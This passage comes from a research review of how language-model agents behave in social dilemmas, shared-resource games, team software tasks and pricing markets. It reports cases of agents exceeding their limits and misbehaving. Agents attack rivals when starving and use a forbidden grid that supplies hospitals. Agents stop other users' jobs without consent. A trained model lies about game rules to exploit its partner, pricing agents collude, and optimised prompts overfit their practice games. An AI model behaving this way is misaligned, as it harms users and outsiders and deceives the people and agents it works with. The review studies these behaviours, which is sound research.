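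The researchers multiplied all four payoffs by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. Like changing from pounds to pence, this doesn't alter the best choice for a player who cares only about penalties. The experiment covered ten scales and five prompt languages, with 10,000 games in total.

Every model's cooperation rate changed across the ten scales, and the table gives the lowest and highest rates. Each agent's prompt also included a line saying that the agent was either cooperative or selfish. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was for "cooperative" agents than for "selfish" ones.

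| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, two smallest scales | Persona effect, larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Behavior changed most at small payoffs, mostly below the original scale. Grok mainly defected when the penalties were tiny fractions and cooperated in most rounds when they were ordinary sizes. Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the numbers grew. The average over all five models varied by only about 15 points because the models moved in different directions, so it is a poor summary of any one of them.

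At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, this effect reversed for Claude and Gemini but not for Qwen and Grok. An experimenter who added a selfish persona to make a model attend to its own payoffs could therefore get more cooperation instead of less.

Han and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Fractions may be unfamiliar as payoffs, or a model may split them into tokens differently from whole numbers. The story about a criminal interrogation and the line about the agent's character also stay the same while the penalties shrink, so a model that responds to both the story and the penalties might respond mostly to the story when the penalties are tiny. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

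Grok's results suggest that a model can be sensitive to numbers without responding to incentives. Its contributions in the collective-risk game showed no stable response to a change in risk that should have mattered a great deal. Yet its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma moved by 64 points when the payoffs were rescaled, which should have made no difference. Rescaling had no significant effect on people.

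Every agent had a persona, so the experiment did not measure how the models would have played without one. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told players to maximise a reward, which makes comparisons between languages unreliable, though the wording within each language stayed the same at every scale.

### Incentives that did change behaviour

Other experiments suggest that models can respond strongly when a rule makes cooperation clearly worthwhile. In *CoopEval*, recent models mostly defected in one-shot dilemmas, but contracts and mediators were effective at getting them to cooperate.

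A contract changes the payoffs directly. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if both players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 3, the defector ends up with 2 and the cooperator with 3. Greed falls from 2 to −1 and fear from 1 to −2, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

A mediator chooses moves for the players who ask it to. It can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 3 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.

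The effect of these mechanisms is stronger evidence that models respond to incentives than a low cooperation rate in an ordinary dilemma, because cooperation rises when the incentives favour it. However, the mechanisms change the prompt as well as the payoffs. The prompt has to explain the contract or mediator, and that explanation may itself suggest cooperating. Repeating the game appears to be a less dependable way to sustain cooperation, since Huynh and colleagues cite *CoopEval* for the finding that cooperation under repetition weakens when the other players vary.

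The evidence on reasoning models is more mixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Agents also chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. The prompts did not state a goal.

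If all seven agents joined the same group, each contributed token returned about 0.23 to its giver, so contributing lost the giver tokens unless it helped to avoid punishment or earn rewards. Llama-3.3-70B nevertheless contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. The study defines free-riding as contributing 5 tokens or fewer, which o1-mini did 69 per cent of the time and GPT-4o never did.

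This result agrees with Li and Shirado's earlier finding that reasoning often reduces cooperation. It also shows that some models free-ride without being told to be selfish. But differences between models at one multiplier don't show how any of them responds when the multiplier changes. A model that free-rides at one multiplier might still keep its tokens at another that makes contributing profitable.

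Not all the reasoning models behaved like simple payoff-maximisers either. With a medium amount of reasoning, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and contributed 11.1 tokens on average. Without any punishment, each agent would have earned about 46.6 tokens a round, including its allowance for sanctions. The agents earned 41.5, so punishment reduced each agent's earnings by about 5 tokens. Punishment can be worthwhile if it raises later contributions, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that this group earned less than the GPT-4o group, which almost never punished anyone.

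### Habit, another goal or failure to act

A model that plays the same way when the payoffs change may be following a fixed habit or pursuing a goal other than the stated payoff. It may also be able to identify the choice with the higher payoff but fail to use that information when it acts. The collective-risk experiments offer some evidence on each explanation, and the right one probably differs between models.

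Grok's play looks most like a habit. It contributed far more than its share when the risk was zero, when the pool was already full, and when it was told that only its own cash mattered. But one rewording of the rules reduced its average contribution from about 35 units to about 21, so the habit depended on the prompt's wording. Qwen's missed last payment also looks like a habit, although it too varied with the wording.

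Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk when the prompt stated a selfish goal, so a fixed habit is a poor explanation of their contributions without that instruction. Ordinary concern for other players can't explain them, since contributions at zero risk help nobody. The two models may have treated reaching the target as the task. The more neutral prompt still mentioned a threshold of 120 and an average of 2 units per player, which may have been enough to suggest this.

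Even with the selfish goal, Claude and Gemini gave about 20 units when the risk was 10 per cent. They may have failed to act on a comparison they could make correctly. Alternatively, they may have preferred to keep 20 units for certain, since they were instructed to care about their own cash but not how much risk to accept. Huynh and colleagues calculate that this preference requires fairly strong risk aversion.

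The questions about payoffs don't establish why contributions failed to follow the risk, because the researchers asked them only with the standard prompt and never at zero risk. A more direct test would tell the model to maximise its average cash over many games, so that caution would be a weak explanation for its choices. Before each move, the test would ask the model to compare the available choices, then include its answer in the prompt for that move. If contributions began to follow the risk, the earlier problem was probably a failure to make or use the comparison. If the model kept giving 20 units after writing that this would lower its average payoff, a habit or a different goal would be a more likely explanation.

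## Scarcity and group size among language agents

Models that ignore a probability in their prompt might still react when a resource is scarce or when many agents share it. Researchers have now tested both effects on frozen models. The scarcity experiments can change how much an agent gains from aggression, how hard its task is, and the story in its prompt. In Gathering, attacks became more valuable when apples regrew more slowly, so an experiment with language models reproduces that finding only if it also changes the value of aggression.

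### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models into a grid based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for food. Agents lose energy at every step, gain 50 units from each energy source, and die when they run out. They can share energy or attack a nearby agent, which kills it and gives the attacker its energy. The prompt explains these rules but sets no goal.

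In the scarcity test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. The researchers then repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
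| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The results are consistent with GPT-4o attacking in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

Scarcity makes attacking more attractive only to an agent that wants to survive, and the prompt doesn't include an instruction to survive. An agent that stays put with 20 units of energy lasts about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour roughly doubles that. Where food is plentiful, an attack can yield far more energy, since one agent in a published example held 343 units, but the attacker doesn't need it to stay alive.

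Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models absorbed a survival instinct from human writing. The story in the prompt may matter just as much, because the "game" sentence made GPT-4o attack much less without changing any payoffs. Removing the word "kill" made little difference in preliminary tests, so that word alone probably isn't responsible.

The study also lacks a matching trial in which the same two agents have food nearby. Agents did have food in longer runs, where GPT-4o often shared and occasionally attacked, but those runs also involved up to 60 agents. The experiment shows that some models attack when starving, but not how much of that behaviour is due to scarcity.

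### Half as many jobs

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) compares plenty with scarcity more directly. Five small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, spend energy on every token they generate and earn it by answering exam questions. Larger models spend more per token. An agent that runs out of energy stops playing until another agent donates some. Agents are prompted to survive and, depending on the condition, to maximise either their own energy or the group's total.

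The researchers cut the number of available jobs from twelve to six per round and left the survival story unchanged. When agents pursued their own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds with either number of jobs. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 14.0 active rounds to 9.2, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 5.2 to 7.2. Each condition had only five runs, and these averages varied widely between runs, so neither change is strong evidence that the number of jobs mattered.

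When agents pursued the group's total, two of the small models went from earning less energy than they spent to earning more under scarcity. Hansen and colleagues tentatively suggest that a shorter list of jobs made choosing easier, since agents spent less energy on their decisions. Under scarcity, agents also chose the same job more often and had to split the reward. With selfish goals, these clashes rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run.

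This kind of scarcity changed how hard it was to earn a living, but agents had no way to attack one another. Even with six jobs, each of the five agents could take a different one, although the number of jobs offering the highest reward fell from four to two.

In a separate experiment with all twelve jobs, an agent could spend 10 energy to cancel the reward for one job. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in total. With six jobs, sabotage would be more likely to hit a job that a rival wanted, though the saboteur would still give up its own chance to work that round. Hansen and colleagues did not test scarcity and sabotage together, a combination that would have been closer to Gathering.

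### A reserve that refills more slowly

Much of the work on language agents and shared resources builds on GovSim (2024), a simulation in which groups of models harvest a renewable resource. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), most groups in GovSim failed to preserve the resource, and later studies found that the outcome also depends on shared norms, unequal power and mechanisms that support cooperation. The 2026 paper's own experiment varies only scarcity.

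Four copies of a model share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and collects 7.25 by day, so it is 2.75 short and the group is 11 short. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. Each day it grows by

rS(1 − S/K),

where S is the energy stored, K is the capacity and r is the regeneration rate. Growth peaks at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. The researchers varied only r. The prompt tells each agent to keep its own electricity running, and warns that heavy use can reduce the reserve's capacity.

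The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, as a fraction of the half-full level. The group's shortage was 11 kWh in every column.

| Model | Peak growth 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it regrew fast enough to meet their needs and depleted it when it didn't. At the slowest regrowth rate, they emptied it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs.

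Agents that ignored scarcity would produce the same pattern, even though it looks like a response to scarcity. Suppose each agent stores all its daytime energy in its own battery and requests whatever it still needs at night. Each battery starts with 2.5 kWh, so each agent requests 0.25 kWh on the first night and 2.75 kWh on every later one. Over twelve rounds, the group's average request is 1.11 times the peak growth at the slowest rate, and the reserve is almost empty after round 14. Grok's average request was also 1.11 times peak growth, and its groups emptied the reserve in round 14.3 on average. GPT requested slightly less and Gemini considerably more.

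Grok, at least, seems to have behaved as it would have with plenty of energy. In Gathering, by contrast, slower regrowth led to agents that behaved differently. Agents in the energy game could not attack each other, so scarcity changed only the later harm from taking energy now. The result is closer to the depleted orchards in OpenSocialJax than to aggression between rivals.

Saving the reserve would have required little sacrifice. At the slowest rate, the group's demand exceeded peak growth by about 1.8 kWh per round. Each agent could have covered its share of that gap by cutting roughly half a kWh from the 3 kWh it didn't strictly need.

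Self-interest doesn't fully explain the depletion either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested players would act in a simplified version of the game where each follows a constant policy. These players kept the reserve at least half full at every regeneration rate when the discount factor was 0.95, but depleted it about as badly as Grok did when it was 0.90. The researchers say the models behave like impatient optimisers, though they note that poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could produce the same behaviour. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall at the slowest regeneration rate from 0.455 to 0.102 but had no clear effect on the other two models.

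*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) gives agents facing scarcity a harmful option. Four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns. They can draw power from a shared battery or take a larger amount from a forbidden grid, described in the prompt as supplying hospitals and homes. With medium or high resources, agents have enough power to survive without using the battery or the grid. With low resources they need more, though equal shares of the battery would keep everyone alive.

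In nearly half of the 11 models, resource pressure substantially increased unethical actions. Scarcity made a harmful action more useful for survival here, so the study is more like Gathering. But the victims are people outside the game, so harming them doesn't weaken a competitor. Some models also used the grid repeatedly when they didn't need it, and agents almost never gave each other power at any resource level.

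### The same strategies in larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of group size. Willis also led the study described earlier that placed one to seven learners in Commons Harvest. In the new study, a language model writes a strategy in plain English and then turns it into a computer program. The program plays without further calls to the model, which makes groups of hundreds practical.

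The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each 20-round game, each model wrote 512 "Collective" strategies, from prompts with words such as "altruistic", and 512 "Selfish" ones, from prompts with words such as "self-interested". The strategies are programs that receive only the number of others who cooperated in earlier rounds, so they can't single out a free-rider.

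- In the public goods game, a player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players.
- In the collective-risk game, a player again keeps or gives up one unit. Everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common-pool game, a player takes a small or a large share of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the large share in the first round, the stock disappears for good.

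Willis and colleagues drew strategies from a single model and ran groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 with every mixture of the two attitudes. They scored each group's total payoff from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest possible).

In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of Collective and Selfish strategies. In groups of 64, even its Collective strategies reached only about half the possible score. Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies did well together at every group size, but groups with a Selfish majority did worse as they grew. Larger Selfish-majority groups also did worse in the collective-risk game.

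In the public goods game, welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40 per cent, while Gemini's groups did well even when all the strategies were Selfish. Many of Gemini's Selfish programs cooperated in the first round, which led other conditional cooperators to keep cooperating. GPT's typical Selfish program starts by defecting, and it defects permanently if fewer than half of its opponents cooperate in each of two consecutive rounds, so a group of these programs never cooperates.

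The same programs played at every group size. The models wrote them for a game with n players without knowing what n would be, so no model chose to cooperate less after learning that its group was large. A program's fixed rules can still use n.

Chance can produce part of the size effect, since larger groups can fail more often even if each player behaves the same way. If every player in the collective-risk game contributes with a probability of 40 per cent, a group of four reaches the required half about 52 per cent of the time. A group of 64 does so about 7 per cent of the time, because the share of players who contribute in a large group is rarely far from 40 per cent.

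These results agree in direction with the commons game, where larger groups of learners depleted the apples. They also show that fixed strategies can produce a group-size effect without noisy rewards or changing estimates. But the causes overlap only partly, because Q-learners, unlike these programs, adapted to the incentives of their particular group.

### When users copy what pays

To study what happens if users can switch, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by its model and attitude. In every generation, users play four games in random groups. Each user then compares its payoff with that of another user and may copy that user's choice. The payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the probability of copying is

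1 / (1 + e^−(other's payoff − own payoff)).

Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, and the largest possible payoff gap raises this only to 73 per cent. Selection is therefore mild in each generation, but the simulation runs for 2,000 generations. Occasional random changes keep every option available. The simulation covers only groups of 4 and 64, with all three models in the same population.

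| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the larger groups, copying favoured Selfish strategies much more strongly, and welfare was far lower in all three games. A small share of Collective users didn't always mean a poor result. In the collective-risk game, groups of four reached 57 per cent of the possible welfare range with only 18 per cent Collective users, partly because half the group can avert the disaster.

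In the public goods game, the multiplier stays at 2 whatever the group size, so each contribution returns far less to its giver in larger groups. The result can't show what group size would do if that return stayed the same. The multiplier has no such effect in the other two games, but each player in a larger group still has less influence over whether the group succeeds.

Willis and colleagues suggest that Collective strategies survive in small groups because some groups are entirely Collective and earn much more. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 random groups of four is entirely Collective, but almost no groups of 64 are. However, the results hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out lucky groupings. Reciprocity may therefore matter more. Each player's move is a third of what any opponent responds to in a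 group of four, but less than 2 per cent in a group of 64.

The imitation result is closer to reinforcement learning than the fixed-strategy result is, because payoffs affect which behaviour becomes common. However, the users adapt, not the agents, and they can choose only among strategies the models have already written. Varying the strength of selection changed the exact shares, but larger groups still had a greater risk of poor outcomes.

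### One agent per user

In more realistic tasks, larger groups can fail because too few agents act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens that is too small for all their jobs. Each agent has information about how important its own user's jobs are and can message the other agents.

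Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for a coordinator running the same model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. Without messages, the Opus teams achieved 7 per cent and the Sonnet teams 2 per cent.

The share of agents that ever acted fell sharply as teams grew. For Sonnet 5, it dropped from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 82 to 25 per cent, but its average number of active agents rose slightly. Jobs and budgets also differed between team sizes, so this is a weaker test of size than the one by Willis and colleagues, who reused the same strategies.

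In *Worse Together*, performance fell in larger teams, as it did among learners in the commons game, but those learners took too much, while many of the language agents did nothing. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) similarly reports underuse in groups of nine agents.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This recalls the commons game, where agents that drove out competitors helped to preserve the apples. But the token budget was scarce in every scenario, so the experiment doesn't show whether greater scarcity would have led to more interference.

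Paliskara and colleagues also added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. It improved results at every team size, even when it could only give advice. Since each user still had a separate agent and the budget was no larger, competing interests alone can't explain the original failure. The comparison with a coordinator doesn't isolate the effect of those interests, because a coordinator also has every request in one prompt and needs no messages.

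Failures in other settings seem to have similar practical causes. In a clinic with a full calendar, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. When assistants placed a shared order or booking, an agent often completed it before an important message had entered its prompt. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73 per cent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46 per cent from simply rerunning them.

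### When nobody checks the whole

A team can do worse than one agent even when its members share a goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave software tasks either to one agent or to a team of agents made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at a low average cost, but no program could do both.

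Programs built by teams caught fewer cases than programs built by a single agent. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and between 1 and 5 points lower for two other models. But when agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also handle it. Each programmer on a team had one part to build, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, a single agent's estimated advantage was 24 points, which shrank to about 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours.

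This statistical evidence is weaker because another language model identified the behaviours from transcripts after being told how well each program had performed. That could have influenced its judgement, although it had to quote evidence for each behaviour. For the recommender, the same behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model.

The experiments that changed who was responsible are more convincing. Giving one programmer authority over the safety of the whole sepsis program raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Combining this with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy. Group chats and mutual reviews did not consistently help.

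The study compares one agent with a team of nine and no sizes in between, so it doesn't show whether the problem grows with each added agent. No agent earns more by leaving safety to the others, so the setting isn't a social dilemma. The nearest reinforcement-learning counterpart is therefore the group of seven learners in Commons Harvest that shared every reward equally and still collected less than one agent alone. Both teams did worse without any conflict of interest, but the learners failed to discover how to coordinate, whereas the language agents mostly did their assigned jobs, which didn't include checking the result.

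## Learning through retraining and selection

The transfer argument assumes that language agents do not update their weights from play. This is true by definition within a game, and it can stay true for much longer. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime. But developers train new models, and users can change their prompts or switch models at any time, so a model that never changes may still be one step in a longer learning process.

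### Four timescales

Experience can change how language agents play over four periods.

- Within one episode, the prompt gains a longer record of moves and payoffs.
- Across episodes, an agent's notes or a revised prompt carry lessons into the next game.
- Over weeks or months, users drop models and prompts that earn little and copy those that earn more.
- At longer intervals, developers retrain models and so change their weights.

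Weights are fixed only between retrainings, so the premise holds for the first three periods but fails for the fourth if developers train on the results of play. The experiments on notes and history described earlier cover the first two periods.

### Training language models on social dilemmas

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

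The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt labels the moves A and B and does not name the game.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. Each states how much they want to keep. If the two claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. The pair earns most when each item goes to whoever values it more, but each player earns more by claiming everything.

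The third game, Trust-and-Split, has ten coins and adds communication. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends the other one message, and then both make their claims. If both claim all ten coins, each gets five, so they earn 50 and 5, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other earns 100 and the average is 50.

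The ordinary training method was a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It makes a reply more likely if the player's later rewards exceed the average in comparable games, and less likely if they fall short. Each model played against itself, and the method scored each player's replies using only that player's rewards.

Every model in every game ended up close to the payoff for greedy play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started above that level and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more before their payoffs collapsed. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly reported their hands and then claimed all the coins.

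Ordinary learners with small networks usually reach this outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The language models reached it even though their earlier training had made them fairly cooperative. The payoffs didn't make it inevitable, because grim trigger can sustain cooperation at discount factors of 0.5 and above when the players don't know which round is last, and the training used 0.9.

### What Advantage Alignment changes

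Piche and colleagues then kept the games the same and changed the update rule. Their method, Advantage Alignment, has the same aim as LOLA, the opponent-aware method described earlier, but needs much less computation. The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

Both GRPO and Advantage Alignment use a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better a move turned out than expected. Ordinary training weights the update for player 1's move in round t by its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

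A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ,

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. A²ₜ is the other player's advantage in the current round, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. With β = 0, only the ordinary update remains.

Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, and consider only one earlier round. In the current round, Player 1 makes a generous move, with an advantage of −1 for itself and 2 for the other player.

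- If player 1's advantage in the previous round was 2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.62. The total is 0.62, so training encourages the generous move.
- If it was −2, the added term is −1.62 and the total is −2.62, so training discourages generosity more strongly than the ordinary update would.

The update therefore favours helping a partner after good rounds and withholding help after bad ones. Training requires the other player's advantages, but the finished model plays without them. Piche and colleagues also trained agents against a mixture of current and past versions of themselves, so that they didn't adapt only to their latest opponent.

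The table gives average rewards per round for Qwen2.5-7B, over eight training runs per game. Where two numbers appear, the first is for the player named first. The cooperative and greedy players in Split No-Comm were simple programs. In Trust-and-Split, they were models trained with GRPO. The cooperative models were trained to maximize the sum of both players' rewards, and the greedy models to maximize only their own.

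| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did well together and lost little to greedy players, but they partly exploited unconditional cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they averaged 2.96 points a round, where mutual cooperation gives 3. Removing the added term while keeping the past opponents reduced this average to 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection.

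This is a learning-dynamics finding in a language model, because the update changed while the game stayed the same. The same study also has an incentive finding. Models trained with GRPO on the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9 when playing each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum.

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on OLMo 3 7B broke down into malformed text. Without past opponents, agents fell back to greedy play in Split No-Comm but still cooperated in the other two games.

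### A learner against a frozen model

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen agent with GRPO against a frozen partner, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 updates, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which would make its own coins worth more, and GPT-OSS accepted the claim. A single run against GPT-5 Nano produced a similar result after about 150 updates.

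When the frozen partner was a model trained with Advantage Alignment, however, the new learner could not exploit it and learned to cooperate. Similarly, in the 1996 experiments described earlier, Q-learners learned to play well against the fixed strategy tit-for-tat. Freezing an agent's weights therefore doesn't by itself make the agent exploitable. But if a frozen agent has a weakness, it can't correct it through training, and a learning opponent has time to find it.

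### Collusion after training ends

Some pricing software arrives with a trained policy and keeps adapting in use, so it falls between a learner and a frozen agent. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) study such software in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They cite earlier work in which Q-learners took about 1.5 million rounds to learn to collude. When researchers paired trained learners with new partners, collusion could fade and take about 40,000 more rounds to return. Those 40,000 rounds would take more than a year for a seller that changes its price every 15 minutes, so Luo and colleagues tested what happens within 10,000 rounds, or about three months.

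The researchers first trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and sorted many of them into three groups. Policies in the first group colluded little with their training partners. Those in the second colluded but were easy for a well-informed rival to exploit. Those in the third, "robust" group did well even against such a rival. Each firm then chose a type of policy and a learning rate for deployment, and the researchers looked for equilibria in these choices.

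The collusion scale runs from 0 per cent, where profits are at the competitive level, to 100 per cent, where they match those of a monopoly. With equal costs, both firms chose exploitable policies with a learning rate of 0.5 in one equilibrium, and collusion reached about 70 per cent. In another equilibrium, firms mixed several choices and collusion reached about 50 per cent. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80 per cent with little or no further adaptation.

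The best learning rate depended on what a policy had already learned. Exploitable policies did better with fast learning, which let them respond sooner to a hostile rival, while robust policies tended to do better with slow learning, which preserved a strategy that already worked. This qualifies the earlier finding that slow learning helps cooperation, which came mostly from learners that started without a trained policy.

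Pessimistic starting estimates also reduced collusion, as did changes to the game. Collusion no longer persisted when one firm had lower costs than the other, because the lower-cost firm gained more from undercutting.

Luo and colleagues ran a smaller test with GPT-5 Mini, using four prices and 50 rounds. The model's weights stayed fixed, and its "pretraining" was a record of earlier games in the prompt. Without a record or strategic advice, it charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices. With a record of play against a robust Q-learner but still no advice, it earned close to the monopoly profit against a copy of itself. Since only the record differed, past play influenced prices without any weight update.

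In another version, the prompt contained a record of play against tit-for-tat and advised the model to predict its rival's strategy. After a long period of competition, this agent sometimes restored high prices by repeatedly offering them. All the language agents stopped changing their policies after about 30 rounds. The result may not extend to other models, since GPT-5 Nano mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever its opponent did.

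### Prompts that improve between episodes

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) adapted models through both their prompts and their weights. In the paper's game, two agents each choose an option, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can earn a reward by answering its own question, or pay to find out which option is unsafe for its partner and post a warning. The team succeeds only if both agents choose the best safe option.

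One method, GEPA, changed the model's instructions rather than its weights. Between rounds of practice, the model reviewed its own play and scores and proposed better instructions. For the model Muse Spark 1.1, this raised team success from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the share of opportunities in which agents paid for information fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the practice games, the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions told agents to avoid it and take the next best.

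Malenfant then froze these prompts and changed which options were unsafe. Team success fell to 12.5 per cent when safety was unrelated to value, and to zero when the lowest-value option was unsafe. With its original prompt, the model succeeded in 89.1 and 100 per cent of these games, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 also reached full success with each of three optimised prompts, but only the prompt that kept agents paying for information still worked after the change.

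Like the lessons that Madmoun and Lahlou gave their players, these prompts were too closely tied to earlier games. GEPA rewarded the team's average score, so this setup doesn't test what happens when each agent improves its prompt for its own benefit. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Tian that comes closer to testing this, in which a language model wrote strategic guidance that two pricing agents used to coordinate their prices.

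The weight training in Malenfant's study doesn't test self-interested learning either. One method trained models to imitate scripted examples of cooperation, which raised team success for the small model SmolLM3-3B from 0.9 to 64.7 per cent. Another used reinforcement learning, but rewarded target actions and a valid format instead of the agent's own payoff.

In a separate test without any adaptation, Malenfant varied the cost of information and the agent's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol started paying for information almost exactly where it became profitable for the agent, and Claude Opus 4.8 came close. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9 per cent of the cases where paying left it worse off, although it could correctly compare the payoffs. Users who judge an agent only by its own earnings might replace one that behaves like this, even if it helps the team.

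### How copying resembles learning

The usual model of such replacement is the copying rule in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, where selfish strategies spread in large groups. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version that multiplies the payoff difference by λ, the strength of selection. With λ = 1, an agent has about an 88 per cent chance of copying another that earns 2 points more. With λ = 0.1, the chance is about 55 per cent, so higher earnings have little effect on which agents are copied. Less successful strategies can also spread by chance.

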